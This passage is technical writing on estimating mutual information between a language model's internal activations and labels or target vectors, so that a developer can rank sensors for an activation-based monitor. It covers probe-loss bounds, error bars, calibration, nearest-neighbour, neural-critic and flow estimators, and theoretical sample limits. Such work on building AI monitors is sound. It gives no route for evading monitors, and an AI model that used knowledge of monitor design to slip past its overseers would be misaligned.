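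### From a probe's loss to bits

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of the label $y$ given the reading $x$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probe's estimate of it. The probe's loss on one example is the sum of two terms:

$$-\log_2 q(y \mid x) = -\log_2 p(y \mid x) + \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

Over many examples, the first term averages to $H(Y \mid X)$ and the second to the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. Subtracting the total from the label's entropy gives the lower bound from the previous section, $H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid X)$. Apart from sampling error in the measured loss, the bound falls short of the true information by this average divergence. For example, if answers with a certain reading are false 90% of the time, a probe that outputs 80% adds 0.05 bits to its expected loss on those answers. An overconfident probe that outputs 99% adds more,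 0.21 bits.

A balanced label has an entropy of 1 bit. If a probe has a held-out loss of 0.30 nats, the unit that most software uses, dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts the loss to 0.433 bits. The sensor therefore has at least $1 - 0.433 = 0.567$ bits of information about the label.

The label's entropy, $H(Y)$, is the same for every sensor tested on the same examples, so ranking sensors by this bound gives the same order as ranking them by held-out loss, lowest first. Converting to bits only adds a scale, on which 0 means no better than always guessing the base rate and $H(Y)$ means perfect prediction.

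Lower bounds may rank sensors differently than the true values would. If the bound is 0.6 bits for one sensor and 0.5 for another, the second may still have more information that its probe failed to extract. Pimentel and colleagues note that the difference between two bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference. Each bound estimates the information that its type of probe can use, minus whatever training failed to find.

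The score cannot exceed the label's entropy, so even a perfect detector scores only 0.081 bits if 1% of answers are false. A developer should therefore report the entropy alongside the score.

### How precise the estimate is

The held-out loss is an average, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by the square root of their number. With a standard deviation of 0.8 bits and 2,000 independent examples, this is $0.8/\sqrt{2000} \approx 0.018$ bits, so the 95% interval around the score of 0.567 runs from about 0.53 to 0.60. High dimension does not make the bound harder to measure, because the probe turns each reading into a single probability before any averaging. It does make the probe harder to train, which can put the bound far below the true information.

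Comparisons between sensors can be more precise if every sensor is tested on the same examples. Some answers are hard to classify from any layer, so they raise the losses of all the probes. Subtracting one sensor's loss from another's on each example removes most of this shared variation. If both losses have standard deviation $s$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the difference has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. For $s = 0.8$ bits and $\rho = 0.9$, this is 0.36 bits, which gives a standard error of 0.008 bits over 2,000 examples. Testing the two sensors on separate sets of 2,000 would give a standard error of 0.025 bits. A difference of 0.02 bits is therefore 2.5 standard errors with pairing and less than one without it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of question-by-question difference for comparing language models.

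These figures assume that the examples are independent, but paraphrases of the same question are usually correlated. Suppose the 2,000 examples are 200 questions with ten paraphrases each, and the losses on two paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ times larger, and the standard error rises from 0.018 to 0.042 bits. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the usual ones.

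The score is harder to estimate when the target is rare. The sensor in the first section's table had 0.019 bits when 1% of answers were false. A random sample of 2,000 answers would contain only about 20 false ones, and the standard error would be about 0.006 bits, a third of the score. Testing on 1,000 false and 1,000 true answers, and weighting the two groups by 1% and 99%, reduces the standard error to about 0.001 bits. The probe's probabilities must then match the 1% base rate, and the extra false answers must resemble those the monitor will meet in use, which is doubtful if the developer had to stage them.

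### When a probe has more weights than examples

A probe with more weights than examples can separate its training set even when the labels are random. Once it has, enlarging the weights makes its probabilities more extreme and lowers the training loss. Without a penalty on large weights, training keeps enlarging them, and the loss approaches zero. Every sensor then scores nearly the full entropy of the label on the training set, so these scores are useless for ranking sensors.

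On held-out examples, the same probe can do worse than guessing. For example, suppose the labels are random and balanced, and the probe puts 99% on one answer or the other for every example. If it is always right on the training set, it scores 0.99 bits there. On held-out examples it is right half the time, so its average loss is 3.33 bits and its score is −2.33 bits. That score is still a valid lower bound on the information, but it is useless because mutual information is never negative.

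Overconfidence can also hide a good sensor. Suppose a probe picks the correct label for 90% of held-out examples in a balanced set.

| Probability on the chosen label | Held-out loss | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.998 bits | 0.002 bits |

The classifications are identical in both rows, but the rows differ in calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier's loss into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible adjustment of the classifier's outputs. For the logarithmic loss used here, the label's entropy minus the refinement error is exactly the mutual information between the probe's output and the label. Recalibrating a probe therefore removes the part of the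 gap that comes from badly scaled probabilities. The rest is information about the label that is in the activations but not in the probe's output.

Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate, multiplies the probe's log-odds by a single number. In the table, multiplying by 0.32 turns 99.9% into 90% and restores the score to 0.531. Unbalanced labels also require adding a constant to the log-odds. This step fits at most two numbers, so it is unlikely to overfit much as long as it uses examples the probe did not train on.

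Recalibration cannot fix a probe that has learned the wrong direction. With more dimensions than examples, many directions separate the training set by chance, and a weakly penalised probe will partly rely on them. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes on activations of about 4,000 dimensions. A much stronger penalty on squared weights raised the average AUROC of their best-layer probes from 0.935 to 0.957. Rescaling a probe's output does not change its AUROC, so the improvement came from better directions.

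The best penalty for calibration is generally not the best for refinement, as Berta and colleagues show mathematically for high-dimensional logistic regression. They recommend choosing the penalty that gives the lowest loss after recalibration. In their experiments on tabular data, this helped on most of the larger datasets, but results were noisier on small ones, so a developer with a few hundred labels should expect less from it.

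A penalty on the weights also makes the score depend on the units of the activations, which unrestricted weights avoid. A layer with larger activations needs smaller weights, so a fixed penalty restricts it less. Using one penalty for all layers can therefore favour some of them for reasons unrelated to the label. Rescaling each activation to unit variance and tuning the penalty separately for each sensor largely avoids this.

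### The procedure

1. The developer splits the labelled examples by source into training, calibration and test sets. All paraphrases of a question, or all tokens of a conversation, go into the same set. Otherwise a probe can do well by recognising the source and recalling its label.
2. For each sensor, the developer rescales the activations using the training set's averages and variances, and trains the type of probe that the monitor will use, at several penalty strengths.
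3. The developer recalibrates each probe on the calibration set and keeps the strength with the lowest loss after recalibration.
4. The test set then gives the score, which is the label's entropy minus the average loss. The test set should play no part in the earlier choices. Pimentel and colleagues followed the same rule when they picked the best of 50 probes on validation data and took their estimate from the test data.
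5. To get error bars, the developer bootstraps the test set: draw as many sources as it contains, with replacement, recompute the differences between sensors, and repeat perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way because paraphrases of one question are not independent.
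6. Finally, the developer repeats the procedure with shuffled labels, which should give a score of about zero.

The bootstrap in step 5 measures only how much the scores vary with the choice of test examples. Repeating the procedure with different training sets shows how much they also vary with the probes' training data.

If the developer tests many sensors and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be too high on average. With 64 equally good sensors and independent errors of 0.018 bits, it would be about 0.04 bits too high. The real bias is usually smaller because errors on a shared test set are correlated. Even so, only fresh examples give an unbiased score for the chosen sensor.

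### What shuffled labels can and cannot detect

*Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) used shuffled labels to check a probe on GPT-2. The probe predicted where the model's loss on the next token would be higher than its confidence and the size of its activation vector suggested. Carmichael measured the probe's success by its rank correlation with the loss, after removing the effects of those two variables. The correlation was 0.292 with the real labels and 0.014 ± 0.019 over ten random shuffles. Such a result makes it unlikely that the probe succeeded by fitting noise or through a scoring mistake.

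How the labels are shuffled matters when examples share a source. Suppose paraphrases of the same question are in both the training and test sets. Shuffling the labels one by one gives these paraphrases different labels, so recognising the question no longer helps, and the score drops to zero despite the leak. If the developer instead gives all paraphrases of a question the same random label, a probe that memorises questions will still score well, which reveals the leak.

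Neither version detects a flawed dataset. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of searching for neurons that respond to politicians. If the negative examples are random words, the probe may find neurons that respond to any person. If the dataset contains only names, the probe may find neurons that respond to anything political. In both cases the real labels would score far above shuffled ones, and the estimate of mutual information with the labels could be accurate, but the labels would be a poor stand-in for what the developer wants to detect.

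Shuffling also cannot show whether the probe had enough training data. Carmichael varied the number of tokens for a small Qwen model with a residual stream of 896 numbers. With fewer than 450 tokens per dimension, the correlation stayed close to the level he treats as undetectable. Above 600 per dimension, it rose to its full value, so the threshold was between about 400,000 and 540,000 tokens. Below that threshold, probes with different random seeds still agreed closely, so the error bars were small despite the lack of data. Other targets need far fewer examples. Khatri's toxicity probes, for instance, reached an AUROC of about 0.85 with 1,400 comments. A simple check is to repeat the procedure with half the training labels. If the score is clearly lower, adding more labels to the full set would probably raise the score and might also change the ranking of the sensors.

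### Nearest neighbours for single neurons

The label score can also be estimated without a probe. For single neurons, Gurnee and colleagues list mutual information with the label as one of several established scoring rules, alongside the difference between class means. A neuron's activation can be related to the label in any way. For example, it might be middling for false answers and either very low or very high for true ones, and a linear probe on that activation alone would miss the pattern.

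Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, describes an estimator that needs no probe. For each example $i$, it finds the $k$-th nearest example with the same label, where $k$ is a small number such as 3. It then counts how many examples with any label lie within that distance, and calls this $m_i$. With $N$ examples in total and $N_{y_i}$ sharing the label of example $i$, the estimate in nats is the average of

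$$\psi(N) - \psi(N_{y_i}) + \psi(k) - \psi(m_i),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The formula compares the share of neighbours with the same label, roughly $k/m_i$, with the share in the whole dataset. In a balanced set with $k = 3$, an example whose three nearest neighbours all have its own label contributes $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, or 1 bit. If it takes six neighbours to find three with the same label, the contribution is −0.09 nats, close to zero.

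Ross compared the nearest-neighbour estimate with one made by dividing the neuron's range into bins that hold equal numbers of examples. Small bins overestimate the information and large ones underestimate it. The best bin size was about 100 examples for one test distribution and about 600 for another, although both datasets had 10,000 examples and the same mix of labels. The nearest-neighbour estimate was accurate for both with any small $k$.

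The method assumes that the values are spread continuously, which fails for a ReLU neuron or a learned feature that is exactly zero on most inputs. If the value is zero on 900 of 1,000 examples with balanced labels, each of those 900 has three same-label neighbours at distance zero, but $m_i$ is about 900. Applied literally, the formula would give each of them a contribution of about −5 nats. *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) fixes this by replacing $k$ with the number of tied examples that have the same label. If that number is 450, the contribution becomes zero, the correct value. For a discrete label and a neuron without ties, this estimator reduces to Ross's when the dataset is large. In the paper's simulations, it did much better than binning or breaking the ties with random noise.

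Ross's formula also accepts vectors, but distances become uninformative as the number of dimensions grows. Consider two classes that vary independently with unit variance in each of 4,096 directions, and whose means are 2 units apart. The squared distance between two examples of the same class averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of about 181. For examples of opposite classes the average is 8,196. The nearest neighbours are therefore an almost even mixture of both classes, and the estimate is close to zero, although the true information is 0.49 bits. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes the problem less severe. But the label may depend on a direction of small variance, and such directions have little effect on distances. (When both variables are long vectors, estimation has further limits.)

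### Two Gaussian classes

The figure of 0.49 bits comes from a formula for a special case. Assume that the activations for each label have a Gaussian distribution, with different means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The information then depends only on the distance between the means, measured relative to the spread within the classes:

$$D = \sqrt{(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1 - \mu_0)}.$$

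All the information lies along one direction, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, which is also the direction of the best linear probe. Projecting onto it and rescaling leaves two bell curves of unit variance whose centres are $D$ apart. Communications engineers have long studied the same problem, with the label as a binary signal and the variation within each class as noise. Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, give the information for equally likely signals as a one-dimensional integral. In bits, and in terms of $D$, it is

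$$I(X;Y) = 1 - \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \log_2\!\big(1 + e^{-Du - D^2/2}\big)\,du \;\approx\; 1 - e^{-0.163 D^2}.$$

*Ergodic Mutual Information for Generalized Fadings* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the approximation on the right for a binary signal in noise.

| Distance $D$ | Error rate of the best probe | AUROC | Information (integral) | Approximation |
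| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.760 | 0.16 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.921 | 0.49 bits | 0.48 bits |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.983 | 0.76 bits | 0.77 bits |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.998 | 0.91 bits | 0.93 bits |

For a weak sensor, the information is about $D^2/8$ nats, so doubling the distance $D$ roughly quadruples the information. Increasing $D$ further adds less and less as the information approaches 1 bit.

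In high dimension, estimating $D$ from all the data and computing the information from it gives a large overestimate. Suppose a sensor of 4,096 numbers has no relation to the label, and the developer knows $\Sigma$ exactly and has 1,000 examples of each class. Random errors in the two estimated means add up over all the dimensions, so the estimate of $D^2$ averages $4096 \times (1/1000 + 1/1000) \approx 8.2$. This corresponds to about 0.7 bits for a sensor that carries no information. Estimating $\Sigma$ as well, with its 8.4 million separate entries, makes the overestimate worse, and with fewer examples than dimensions the estimated matrix cannot be inverted. Held-out data again solves the problem. The developer chooses the direction on the training set, projects the test examples onto it, and measures the distance between the two groups of projected values.

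The Gaussian assumption can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues rejected it for both classes in all nine of their model-dataset combinations. The formula converts an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.31 bits, but the high-or-low sensor from the first section has the same AUROC and carries 0.40 bits when the label is balanced. Converting published AUROCs into bits can therefore rank sensors in the wrong order when their readings have different distributions.

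The error can be larger when a class consists of several clusters. For example, harmful requests may form separate clusters for weapons, fraud and malware. The information has no known closed form for such mixtures (Ding and Ashok, 2021). Their paper, *Bounds on mutual information of mixture data for classification tasks*, derives upper and lower bounds from the distances between pairs of clusters, but the developer must know the clusters' distributions to use them. The encrypted label from the previous section is an extreme case. The label is 1 when the two coins differ, so each class consists of two separate points and both classes have the same mean. $D$ is therefore zero and the formula gives 0 bits, although the sensor determines the label completely.

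## Why estimates fail when both variables have many dimensions

A sensor can share at most 1 bit with a yes-or-no label, but two long vectors can share hundreds of bits. Estimating that much information takes either an enormous number of samples or strong assumptions about how the vectors depend on each other.

### When sensor selection needs this quantity

The main case where both variables have many dimensions is the vector score, which a developer without labels may use to find the sensors that reveal the most about the unread activations. Before training probes on the last token's vector at both layer 14 and layer 20, a developer may also want to know how much information the two vectors share. The target can also be a vector, such as an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises a text) of the answer the model is about to write. Planners of scientific experiments face a similar problem,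 and *Optimal experimental design* (2024) reviews methods for estimating how much information an experiment's outcome would give about a model's unknown parameters.

The exact mutual information between two full layers is as useless as that between the input and a layer, because the earlier layer determines the later one. It is meaningful only for sensors that read part of the network, or for activations with added noise.

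### Histograms and kernels

The oldest method is to sort the values into bins and count how often each combination of bins occurs, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger note in *Estimating Mutual Information* that this estimate converges to the true value if the number of samples goes to infinity first and the bins shrink afterwards, so there must be enough samples to fill the bins.

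With ten bins per axis, two vectors of ten numbers each have twenty axes and $10^{20}$ cells, too many for samples to fill. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) give the general rule in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. If each number has a range $A$ and the finest detail of the distribution has size $a$, an accurate estimate takes far more than $(A/a)^{K}$ samples, where $K$ is the total number of dimensions. They add that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions in total.

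With too few samples, the estimate hardly depends on the data. Suppose the two vectors are independent and uniformly distributed, and the developer has 10,000 samples. Each vector has $10^{10}$ cells, so nearly every sample is alone in its cell. For those samples, the frequencies $p(x,y)$, $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are all 1/10,000, so the estimate is about $\log_2 10{,}000 = 13.3$ bits, although the true value is zero. The estimate would also be about 13.3 bits if the two vectors were identical.

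Kernel methods replace the cells with a smooth bump around each sample and add up the bumps to get a density. If the bumps are narrow, the density at each sample comes almost entirely from its own bump, and the mutual information estimate is again the logarithm of the sample size. Wider bumps overlap, but they blur any detail finer than their width.

### The Kraskov nearest-neighbour estimator

Kraskov and colleagues avoid fixed bins by letting the data set the scale. For each sample, their method finds the $k$-th nearest neighbour in the joint space, where the distance between two pairs $(x,y)$ is the larger of the distance in $x$ and the distance in $y$. It then counts the samples that lie closer than this in $x$ alone, $n_x$, and in $y$ alone, $n_y$. With $N$ samples, the estimate in nats is

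$$\hat I = \psi(N) + \psi(k) - \big\langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1) \big\rangle,$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function from the previous section and the angle brackets mean an average over samples. If the variables are independent, many samples that are close in $x$ are far apart in $y$, so the counts are large and the estimate is near zero. If they depend strongly on each other, samples that are close in $x$ are also close in $y$, and the counts stay small.

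Using one distance for all three densities lets their errors partly cancel. In every test that Kraskov and colleagues ran on independent variables, the estimate averaged zero, though they had no proof that this always holds.

Strong dependence is harder to estimate. The $k-1$ nearer neighbours always count towards both $n_x$ and $n_y$, so the estimate cannot exceed $\psi(N) - \psi(k)$. For 10,000 samples and $k = 3$, this limit is 12.0 bits. The hundred pairs of Gaussian variables from the first section, each with a correlation of 0.9, share about 120 bits. An estimate that high would require more than $10^{36}$ samples.

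Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the true mutual information, even when $x$ and $y$ are single numbers. They traced the problem to the assumption that the density is constant throughout the box around each sample and its neighbours. If $y$ equals $x$ plus a little noise, the samples lie in a thin diagonal strip, and most of the box around a sample is empty. Spreading the probability evenly over the box makes the density look too low, which makes the dependence look too weak.

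One correction to nearest-neighbour estimates uses principal components to fit a smaller, rotated box to each sample's neighbours. It only requires the relationship to be roughly linear within each neighbourhood, and it worked much better than the uncorrected estimate on strongly related pairs of single numbers. But in $d$ dimensions the rotated box has zero volume unless there are at least $d$ neighbours. Two residual-stream vectors of 4,096 numbers each have 8,192 dimensions together, so each sample would need at least 8,192 neighbours, and a neighbourhood that large would hardly be local.

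### Neural critics

Neural estimators learn how the two vectors depend on each other without estimating either vector's density. They use the density ratio

$$r(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which gives how many times more often a pair occurs than it would if $x$ and $y$ were independent. Mutual information is the average of $\ln r$ over true pairs. In monitoring, a true pair would be two readings from the same prompt, and a shuffled pair would combine readings from different prompts. A neural network called the critic takes a pair and outputs a score $T(x,y)$, and training pushes the scores up for true pairs and down for shuffled ones. Below, $\mathbb{E}_P$ is an average over true pairs and $\mathbb{E}_Q$ an average over shuffled pairs.

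MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation) maximises

$$I_{\text{MINE}} = \mathbb{E}_P[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T}].$$

A perfect critic $T$ equals $\ln r$ plus any constant, because the constant adds the same amount to both terms and cancels. When $T = \ln r$, the second term is zero because the average of $r$ over shuffled pairs is 1, so the formula gives the mutual information.

NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, removes the outer logarithm:

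$$I_{\text{NWJ}} = \mathbb{E}_P[T] - \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T-1}].$$

Here a constant no longer cancels, so the critic has to learn $1 + \ln r$ exactly.

InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), turns the problem into multiple choice. In a batch of $K$ true pairs, the critic has to pick out which of the $K$ values of $x$ belongs to each $y_i$:

$$I_{\text{InfoNCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \frac{e^{T(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{T(x_j,y_i)}}\right].$$

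Only the comparison between candidates for the same $y$ matters, so the critic learns $\ln r$ plus an arbitrary function of $y$, as *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) explains.

SMILE comes from Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*. They train the critic as an ordinary classifier that separates true pairs from shuffled ones, so that it learns $\ln r$. They then use a version of MINE's formula that limits the influence of extreme scores:

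$$I_{\text{SMILE}} = \mathbb{E}_P[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathrm{clip}(e^{T}, e^{-\tau}, e^{\tau})\big].$$

The clip function replaces values below $e^{-\tau}$ or above $e^{\tau}$ with those limits, and the user chooses $\tau$.

With exact averages, the formulas for MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE are lower bounds on the mutual information for any critic, just as a probe's loss gives a lower bound for a label. But the developer has only samples, and Poole and colleagues point out that MINE's formula with sample averages is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, and MINE subtracts it, so the estimate tends to be too high. Overfitting can make this much worse. If the critic memorises the training data and gives every true pair a score of 1,000 and every shuffled pair 0, MINE's formula gives 1,000 nats on that data. Testing on held-out pairs reveals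 the memorisation, but all three estimators have other problems even with a perfect critic.

### The ceiling of InfoNCE

InfoNCE cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size $K$. The numerator $e^{T(x_i,y_i)}$ is one of the $K$ positive terms averaged in the denominator, so it is at most their sum, which is $K$ times the average. Each ratio is therefore at most $K$. The estimate is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, so it is at most $\ln K$. For a batch of 128, this limit is 7 bits.

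The estimate also falls short well before the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved a tighter limit. If the true information is $I$ bits, InfoNCE gives at most

$$I - \log_2\!\left(\frac{2^{I}-1}{K} + 1\right).$$

| True information | Highest possible InfoNCE value with a batch of 128 |
| --- | --- |
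| 2 bits | 1.97 bits |
| 5 bits | 4.69 bits |
| 7 bits | 6.01 bits |
| 10 bits | 6.83 bits |
| 20 bits | 7.00 bits |

The estimates for two sensors with 10 and 20 bits of information can therefore differ by as little as 0.17 bits, even with a perfect critic. An imperfect critic could easily reverse their order.

Larger batches raise the ceiling slowly, because $K$ has to double for every extra bit. Each batch requires a score for all $K^2$ combinations, so a ceiling of 20 bits takes a batch of about a million and $10^{12}$ scores. A separable critic, which computes one short vector for each $x$ and one for each $y$ and takes their dot product, makes the scores faster to compute but doesn't reduce the batch size needed. Poole and colleagues combined InfoNCE and NWJ to raise the ceiling to $\ln(K/\alpha)$ nats for a chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a batch of 128, the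 ceiling is 13.6 bits, but lowering $\alpha$ moves the estimate's variance toward the high variance of NWJ.

Ryu and colleagues instead add "none of the candidates belongs to $y$" as an answer to the multiple-choice question. The critic must then learn how likely a pair is in absolute terms, which removes the arbitrary function of $y$. The developer can average the learned $\ln r$ over true pairs, and this average is not capped at $\ln K$. But it is no longer a lower bound, so a high value may be an overestimate.

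### The variance of MINE and NWJ

MINE and NWJ have no fixed ceiling, but both have to average $e^T$ over shuffled pairs. Song and Ermon showed that this average is extremely unstable when the information is large. With a perfect critic and $n$ shuffled pairs, the average of $r$ has a variance of at least

$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n},$$

where $I$ is in nats. The proof is short. Because $r$ averages to 1 over shuffled pairs, its variance is $\mathbb{E}_Q[r^2] - 1$. Weighting shuffled pairs by $r$ turns them into true pairs, so this equals $\mathbb{E}_P[r] - 1$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $r$ is at least $e$ to the power of the average of $\ln r$, and the average of $\ln r$ over true pairs is $I$.

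Suppose $x$ and $y$ always take the same one of 1,024 equally likely values, so they share 10 bits. A shuffled pair matches with probability 1/1,024. Its ratio is 1,024 if it matches and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1, as it should. A sample of 128 shuffled pairs has an 88% chance of containing no match, in which case NWJ with a perfect critic gives 11.4 bits. If the sample contains exactly one match (an 11% chance), NWJ gives −0.1 bits. NWJ is right on average, but each estimate is either somewhat too high or far too low. MINE's formula gives infinity when there is no match.

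To keep the variance constant, $n$ must grow in proportion to $e^{I}$, so each extra bit of information doubles the number of shuffled pairs needed. An imperfect critic may have lower variance, but it gives a looser bound.

SMILE's clipping keeps a few rare pairs from dominating the average, but it introduces bias. In the same example with $\tau = 5$, each match contributes 148 instead of 1,024, so the average over shuffled pairs falls from 1 to about 0.15. SMILE subtracts the logarithm of this average, so the estimate is 12.7 bits instead of 10, even with unlimited shuffled pairs and a perfect critic. SMILE is therefore not a lower bound on mutual information. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) adds that clipping applies only to the shuffled pairs, so the estimator can still be unstable.

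### The theorem of McAllester and Stratos

A better formula cannot fully solve these problems. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on every procedure that guarantees a lower bound without assumptions about the data. Let $B$ be any rule that turns $N$ independent samples of $(X,Y)$ into a number, and suppose that for every possible distribution $B$ is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any $N \ge 50$, with probability at least 0.96,

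$$B \le 2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

The limit is 33.8 bits for 10,000 samples and 47.1 bits for a million. Guaranteeing the 120 bits of mutual information in the hundred Gaussian pairs would take about $10^{17}$ samples.

Many accounts give the limit as $\ln N$, which comes from a different theorem in the same paper. That theorem concerns lower bounds on the KL divergence between two distributions when one is fully known and the other is known only from $N$ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates it for the case where both are known only from samples. That version covers methods that treat true and shuffled pairs as samples from two arbitrary distributions.

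The $2\ln N + 5$ limit holds because a small sample cannot reveal how many rare values a variable has. For discrete variables, mutual information is at most the entropy of $X$, so a guaranteed lower bound on the mutual information is also a lower bound on the entropy. McAllester and Stratos take a distribution with a huge number of possible values and construct a second one that a sample of size $N$ is unlikely to distinguish from it. The second distribution keeps the $kN^2$ most common values, where $k$ is a constant such as 50, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over $kN^2$ of the others. It has at most $2kN^2$ values in total, so its entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2) = 2\ln N + \ln 2k$.

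In a sample of size $N$, the rare values almost never repeat under either distribution (the chance is about 1% when $k = 50$), so the two distributions produce samples with the same pattern of repeats. For example, 10,000 readings that are all different could come from a sensor with ten billion possible readings or from one with $10^{30}$. Since the rule must give a valid lower bound for the impostor, its output must stay below $2\ln N + \ln 2k$, and it will usually give an equally low value for the original distribution. The result extends to continuous variables because fine enough binning approximates their mutual information arbitrarily closely.

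The theorem does not rule out estimating a small amount of information. At 50 samples, the limit is 18.5 bits, far more than a yes-or-no label can have, so the label score is unaffected. The theorem also applies only to guaranteed lower bounds. An estimate without a guarantee can be higher and may be accurate, although nothing in the procedure shows that it is. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) argues that estimators of any kind need exponentially many samples unless they make assumptions. Its example is a variable $Y$ that is determined by $X$ and has $n$ equally likely values. The information $I$ is $\ln n$ nats, so it takes at least $n = e^{I}$ samples to see every value of $Y$ once.

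The accuracy of an estimate can depend heavily on what the developer already knows about the distribution. If the developer knows that the hundred pairs are Gaussian and which variables are paired, estimating each correlation separately from 10,000 samples gives the 120 bits with a standard error of only about 0.13 bits. If the developer knows only that the two vectors are jointly Gaussian, the estimate has to use all the covariances, and random errors in them make it about 0.7 bits too high on average. This bias is roughly $d_X d_Y/2N$ nats, where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the vectors' numbers of dimensions and $N$ is the number of samples. For two vectors with 4,096 dimensions each, it would still be about 12 bits with a million samples.

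Other assumptions limit how complicated the dependence can be, for example by requiring that only a few underlying variables connect the two vectors. The original MINE paper claimed that MINE's error shrinks quickly with sample size under mild conditions, but McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in the proof. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later proved error bounds for MINE that account for the size of the critic. These bounds are consistent with the theorem because they hold only for distributions that meet certain conditions.

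Even with the right assumptions, very strong dependence is hard to measure. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have 9.5 bits of mutual information. Changing the correlation by one part in a million, roughly the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, can change the mutual information by half a bit or more. Foresti and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a separate problem from the shortage of samples. It especially affects readings from neighbouring layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream and may leave some directions almost unchanged.

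### Flow, diffusion and sliced estimators

McAllester and Stratos proposed estimating two entropies instead of the density ratio. One model learns the distribution of $x$, and another learns the distribution of $x$ given $y$. Each model's average loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, and this loss can be measured well with ordinary sample sizes even when the entropy is large. The mutual information estimate is the first loss minus the second. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because either loss may exceed its entropy by more than the other does. On unrelated pairs of news articles, the estimate was −2.4 bits, although mutual information can't be negative.

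A developer who only wants to rank sensors by their information about a fixed target vector needs just one of the two models. As with a label, the target's entropy is the same for every sensor, so the developer can train a model to predict the target's distribution from each sensor and rank the sensors by held-out loss. Poole and colleagues make the same point about comparing variables when the target's entropy is unknown. The shortcut isn't exact for the vector score, because which activations are unread depends on which sensors the monitor reads. It also doesn't help compare the redundancy of different pairs of layers.

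Normalising flows are neural networks that transform a vector invertibly. One flow transforms $x$ and another transforms $y$, and training makes the combined result as close as possible to a joint Gaussian. Invertible transformations do not change mutual information, so the developer can compute it from the covariance matrices of the transformed vectors:

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_x\,\det\Sigma_y}{\det\Sigma_{xy}},$$

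where $\Sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance matrix of the two vectors together. This has no ceiling at the logarithm of the batch size and requires no average over rare shuffled pairs. The drawback is that transforming $x$ and $y$ separately can't make every kind of dependence Gaussian. For example, suppose $x$ and $y$ are single numbers and $y$ is always close to either $x$ or $-x$, with equal probability. Knowing $x$ leaves two separate possibilities for $y$, and a smooth invertible transformation cannot merge them into one bell curve. More flexible versions replace the Gaussian with a richer family, but then the information is harder to compute. Abdelaleem and colleagues also point out that invertible flows cannot reduce the number of dimensions, so they need as many samples as any other method that works in the full space.

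Diffusion estimators such as *MINDE* (2023) measure how much $y$ helps to remove noise from $x$. They add increasing amounts of random noise to $x$ and train a network to estimate the score, the direction in which the noisy value becomes more probable. The network learns one score with access to $y$ and one without. If $y$ is irrelevant, the two are the same. Otherwise, their squared difference, added up over all noise levels, gives the mutual information:

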